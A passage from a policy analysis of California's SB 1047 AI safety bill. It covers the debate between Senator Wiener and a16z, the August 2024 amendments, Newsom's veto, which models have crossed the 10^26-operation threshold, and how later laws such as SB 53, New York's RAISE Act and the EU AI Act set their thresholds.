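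Wiener also said he had written protections for open source into the bill, including an advisory committee and a seat on the board overseeing the Frontier Model Division. Ramaswamy replied that the bill contained no specific protections for open-source models, and that even the tax credits it mentioned would require a separate law. Ramaswamy was largely right. The board seat gave open-source developers representation, but the tax credits were for models the bill did not cover, and the committee's testing guidelines were for models unable to cause critical harm. A developer releasing a covered model with open weights still had to meet all of the bill's duties.

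### Perjury, penalties and proving a negative

Y Combinator had written that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software. Wiener called this "categorically false". Perjury is knowingly making a false statement under oath, so a wrong but good-faith prediction about a model is not perjury. Ramaswamy conceded that this was "generally correct", although he described the California standard more exactly as willfulness.

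His remaining objection was that officers would have to swear to matters of judgment, such as the size of the harms a model might reasonably cause. Their lawyers would advise them to list every danger they could think of, which would make the certificates less informative. This prediction is believable because company disclosures to investors often read that way. But he was wrong to suggest that developers would have to swear to a model's risks before it went on sale. The bill required the first sworn certification within 30 days after release and another each year.

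Wiener misdescribed the bill's civil penalties. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer failed to test a model or reduce catastrophic risks, "and if a catastrophe then occurs". Under the July text, the Attorney General could seek a penalty from a developer that failed to comply with any of the safety duties, even if no harm had occurred. For a training run that cost $139 million, the penalty could reach about $14 million for a first violation and $42 million for a later one. Only court orders, such as an order to delete a model, required actual harm or an imminent threat. The penalty clause that the July amendments replaced had not required harm either.

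Before Ramaswamy replied, Mowshowitz wrote that Wiener "bends over backwards to be polite and precise", while a16z's claims "remain false". This praise is fair for Wiener's account of perjury, most of which a16z's lawyer accepted, but too generous for his account of the penalties and his repeated statement that only $100 million models were covered.

Wiener also argued that people harmed by a model could already sue its developer, whatever the developer's size, under tort law, the law of compensation for injury. Ramaswamy answered that developers usually have contracts with their users, and that these often block negligence claims for purely economic losses. This would matter in a dispute over a faulty business tool, but much less for the harms in the bill, since most victims of a biological weapon would have no contract with the developer and would have lost more than money. But Ramaswamy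 was right that the bill created new liability, because it left tort law in place and added penalties.

Midha had also complained that developers would have to prove a negative, that a model could not cause harm. R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* similarly claims that developers would have to "guarantee that their models cannot be misused". This claim is about the limited duty exemption, which the Assembly committee removed in June. The July text required a safety protocol that, if the developer followed it, "provides reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Like the old exemption, this standard did not require certainty, so a developer could have met it even if someone later found a way to misuse the model.

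Ramaswamy's version of the complaint was better. He wrote that the bill explained what reasonable assurance did not mean but gave no guidance on what it did mean. A developer could have looked to official guidance and its competitors' practices, but it could not have been sure how much testing was enough until a court had ruled on a case.

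## The final bill, the veto and who has crossed the thresholds, August 2024 to December 2026

Thirteen days after Ramaswamy's letter, Wiener announced the last large set of changes to SB 1047. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, summarized them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The changes addressed several of the points a16z had won in the exchange of letters.

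### The August amendments

The final bill added a $10 million minimum to the fine-tuning clause. A company that spent less than that on compute to fine-tune a covered model could not become a developer under the bill, and no agency could change the amount. Only the company's own fine-tuning counted, so a startup was not responsible for work that others had done before it downloaded the model. At 2024 prices the minimum made no difference, because reaching the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million. If the price of computing halved every two years, the minimum would have begun to protect companies after about four years.

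The drafters also used the same figure to define a derivative. In the California Legislature's final text, a fine-tuned copy was a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A copy fine-tuned for $50,000 was therefore neither a derivative nor a covered model. Read literally, the text excused the original developer from preventing harm by the cheap modifications that had worried the Assembly committee. This was probably a drafting error, since the developer's tests still had to address "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning regardless of cost.

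Wiener also dropped the Frontier Model Division. Its main powers went to the existing Government Operations Agency, under a Board of Frontier Models that grew from five members to nine. This only partly met Dean Ball's objection to a new regulator. The agency would have had to update the compute thresholds by January 2027 and every year after that, with the board's approval. Its rules for auditors became binding, and outside audits would have begun in 2026, two years earlier than in the June version.

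The final bill dropped the threat of perjury and would have had company officers sign ordinary statements of compliance. The Attorney General could have sought a civil penalty from a developer only if its violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. That brought the bill close to Wiener's July description of it, which was wrong at the time.

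The final text replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases. It also listed four things for a court to weigh, including how a developer's safety protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. The list provided some of the guidance that Ramaswamy had found missing. A defense of the bill published by Brookings, a think tank, argued that developers already owed reasonable care under tort law, so the bill mostly clarified an existing duty. But no court had yet applied that duty to a frontier model.

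The amendments did not address a16z's larger objections. The bill still covered a startup that spent enough on one model, and it still required anyone releasing an open-weight model to consider what others might do with it. It also kept liability for model developers, which Midha opposed altogether.

### The vote and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 on 28 August, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), and the Senate approved the amended text the next day. Elon Musk, who owned the AI developer xAI, supported the bill, while Nancy Pelosi, the San Francisco congresswoman, opposed it.

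Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, asked whether a law should pick out models by their cost and compute or by the risks they pose. He thought the bill's focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

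Midha had predicted that the threshold would cover too many small developers, whereas Newsom worried that it would miss dangerous models, and his message did not mention startups. A law that measures models cannot meet both objections, because covering smaller dangerous models means covering smaller companies. Only a law that regulates uses, as Midha wanted, could meet both, and Newsom's remarks about high-risk settings suggest a similar approach. But Newsom also accepted that California should not wait for a catastrophe and that safety protocols "must be adopted", which is much closer to Wiener's position.

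Mowshowitz answered that the safeguards Newsom described mostly amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. Legal Dive quoted Wiener as saying the veto left companies facing "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

### Who has trained models above 10^26 operations

In September 2024 the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) thought that the compute threshold probably covered no existing model but would cover the next generation. Ramaswamy's growth estimate implied that a model would first cross it around March 2025. Both were about right, since Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations in training.

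Epoch has published estimates above the threshold for three models. The costs below again assume 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and $2 per chip-hour.

| Model | Developer | Released | Estimated operations | Epoch's confidence | Approximate compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision | $640 million |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | $210 million |
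| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Speculative | $690 million |

The two Grok models would have exceeded $100 million even at fifty cents a chip-hour. It is much less certain that Claude Opus 4 crossed the compute threshold. In its mid-2025 list, Epoch AI thought the model's training compute was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, a range that includes the threshold, and its 2026 table gives no figure for the model.

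Estimates for other closed models can be just as imprecise. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch often infers compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 this way, and if that figure is too low by the average error, the model crossed the threshold. The figure may be too low, because Epoch later put GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 but also believed that GPT-5 had used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

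The public record is even thinner for 2026. Epoch's table has no compute estimate for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Fable 5, and its 2026 summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The summary also reports that frontier training compute is growing about fivefold a year, so OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have very likely all passed 10^26 by now. Three models have a published estimate above the threshold, but the real number above it is probably a good deal higher.

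The two companies in the table are not old technology giants. Anthropic dates from 2021 and xAI from 2023, and investors paid for their early training runs. By Ramaswamy's definition they were startups, so he was right that the bill would soon have covered some. By Wiener's definition they were large labs, since each had hundreds of millions of dollars to spend on a model. (The first company known to have crossed the threshold also belonged to one of the bill's best-known supporters.)

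No small startup appears among the developers of models above 10^26 operations. Even well-funded companies spend only part of their money on the training runs the bill counted. Epoch AI compared the research spending of MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, with the estimated compute of their published models, and found that final training runs accounted for less than half of each company's spending on research and development compute.

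Open-weight models have stayed well below the threshold wherever Epoch has an estimate. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 38 percent of the threshold compute, more than the leading Chinese open-weight models with known figures. The fine-tuning clause applied only to someone who fine-tuned a model that was already covered. Outsiders can use Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 only through their developers' services, so a startup could not have downloaded and fine-tuned them. Epoch does not count fine-tuned versions separately, and xAI or Anthropic may well have done fine-tuning on the scale set by the clause, but they would have been covered already.

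### What forecasters expected

Two groups published forecasts in the spring of 2025. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected that the world's total AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40 percent of it to training released models, falling to 30 percent from 2027, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90 percent of all training compute. Across a thousand runs, the median forecast was 7 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the end of 2025, 24 by the end of 2026 and 81 by the end of 2028 (90 percent range 45 to 148).

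Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached similar numbers starting from investment in the largest training run. It projected about 10 models by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. For 2027, its projections ranged from about 10 in the pessimistic scenario to about 80 in the optimistic one.

The three models with published estimates would put the count at the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range of 3 to 11 for the end of 2025. That is weak evidence that growth was slower than expected, because developers disclose less than they used to. The forecast for 2026 cannot be checked until they disclose more.

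According to both papers, a fixed compute threshold covers more models each year, which supports Midha's prediction if only compute is considered. SB 1047's cost threshold would have slowed that growth. If the price of computing halves every two years from mid-2024, $100 million will buy about 3.4 × 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and the bill would not have covered models trained with less. Kumar and Manning's median estimate for that date is 81 models above 10^26 operations and 27 above 10^27. The bill would therefore have covered between 27 and 81 models, minus any whose developers stayed out of California.

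They also tested a threshold that moves with the largest model. If a law covered every new model within a factor of ten of the biggest training run so far, the median estimate would stay at 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. A regulator could plan for that number, and the law would not cover a startup well behind the leaders. But it would also stop covering some models when someone else built a bigger one, even if those models were as dangerous as before.

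### Strong models from less compute

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and then trained it further to make R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Epoch AI puts the May 2025 version of R1 at 4 × 10^24 operations, including the compute for V3. That is 4% of the bill's compute threshold and would cost about $5.6 million at $2 a chip-hour. In December 2025 DeepSeek released V3.2, at 4.2 × 10^24 operations. V3.2 scored 146.6 on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Grok 4 had scored 147.1 five months earlier, with more than a hundred times the compute.

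DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, was trained with an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 operations, or about $13.5 million of compute. It scored 149.7, just behind GPT-5's 150.0 and ahead of Grok 4. These scores have margins of error several points wide, so the order means little. But a model trained with a tenth of the threshold's compute performed about as well as one trained with five times the threshold.

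Midha was right that developers would soon need far fewer operations to match the largest models. But DeepSeek's models fell further below the threshold as a result, the opposite of what he had concluded. Under the equivalence clause that Wiener deleted in June 2024, a developer that spent $13.5 million on a model like V4-Pro would very likely have had to comply.

The same numbers support Newsom's complaint that a size threshold can miss capable models. How much this matters depends on how quickly smaller models catch up. An October 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that the best open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. A law aimed at the largest models would therefore usually have covered the first model with a new cyber capability, and its tests could have given others a few months' warning. But it would not have required the developers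 of smaller models to add safeguards in response.

### Where later laws draw the line

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047, which he had faulted, but requires much less of developers. Every developer above the threshold must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a committee had earlier proposed a revenue figure of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups. According to the same analysis, SB 53, unlike SB 1047, did not require developers to be able to shut a model down.

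New York's RAISE Act began with thresholds much like SB 1047's. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models trained to imitate one of those models, a method called distillation, if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that brought it into line with California's law, with thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

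The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can contest this. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

| Law | Compute threshold | Money threshold |
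|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | 10^26 | Over $100 million of compute for the run |
| SB 53, California | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | 10^26 | $500 million in revenue |
| AI Act, European Union | 10^25 (presumption) | None |

Small developers are most likely to cross the European threshold of 10^25 operations. A training run of that size costs about $14 million on the assumptions used here. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above the threshold, including several from young companies such as Mistral and Inflection. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated training compute is 3 percent below it, a gap far smaller than the error in the estimate.

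Midha's argument about cheap computing also applies better to SB 53 than to SB 1047. SB 53 has no minimum cost, so the startup that reaches 10^26 operations with $10 million of compute in the early 2030s would have to meet its lighter duties, whereas SB 1047 would have exempted it.

### a16z's case for revenue

By August 2025 Midha, still a general partner at a16z, was describing a political victory. In the podcast episode *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025), he and his colleague Martin Casado described how talk in Washington had shifted from pausing AI to winning a race. According to the firm's summary, they argued that people had wrongly equated open-source AI with nuclear risk, and that policy should look at "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people could already do. SB 1047's final text had partly done this by excluding harms from information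 that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harms to which the model had not materially contributed.

a16z made its detailed case against thresholds a few months later, after California had enacted SB 53 and while New York's bill was pending. In *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, the investor Guido Appenzeller told Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, that any number written into law today is "just a time bomb". He said that chips had become a thousand times faster in ten years, reaching about four quadrillion operations per second, and that one chip would eventually be able to train a model above the limit.

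This is a reasonable long-term worry for a threshold based only on compute. At that peak speed, a single chip would need about 790 years to perform 10^26 operations. If chips improve a thousandfold again, one could do it in nine and a half months. But Appenzeller's example of a limit was 10^23, which Perault likened to the thresholds in the EU's Act and Biden's executive order. The EU's threshold is a hundred times higher than that, and the executive order's is a thousand times higher. A run of 10^23 operations costs about $140,000, so the example makes the laws seem far closer to covering hobbyists than they are.

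Appenzeller argued against cost thresholds, saying that many startups build on open models and cannot know what the original developer spent. He asked whether such a startup should count its own training, the original training or both. SB 1047 had settled this by counting only the company's own fine-tuning. He also said that some of a16z's startups had spent $100 million on training within their first year, but that the average startup in the firm's portfolio adapts an existing model, while the large labs train from scratch. This description of the average startup is hard to reconcile with Ramaswamy's claim that early-stage startups routinely passed $100 million, and is close to what the bill's supporters had been saying.

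a16z preferred revenue as a test, because a company with half a billion dollars in sales can usually afford lawyers. Appenzeller admitted that this too could go wrong, since one company had reached that annual rate after about fifteen months with only tens of employees. The opposite case is more troubling for safety. A law based on revenue alone would have left out Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company with no plans for early sales, however large its models became. Under SB 53 a company like that would still owe the basic duties once it passed 10^26 operations, but it would not have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks until it had something to sell.
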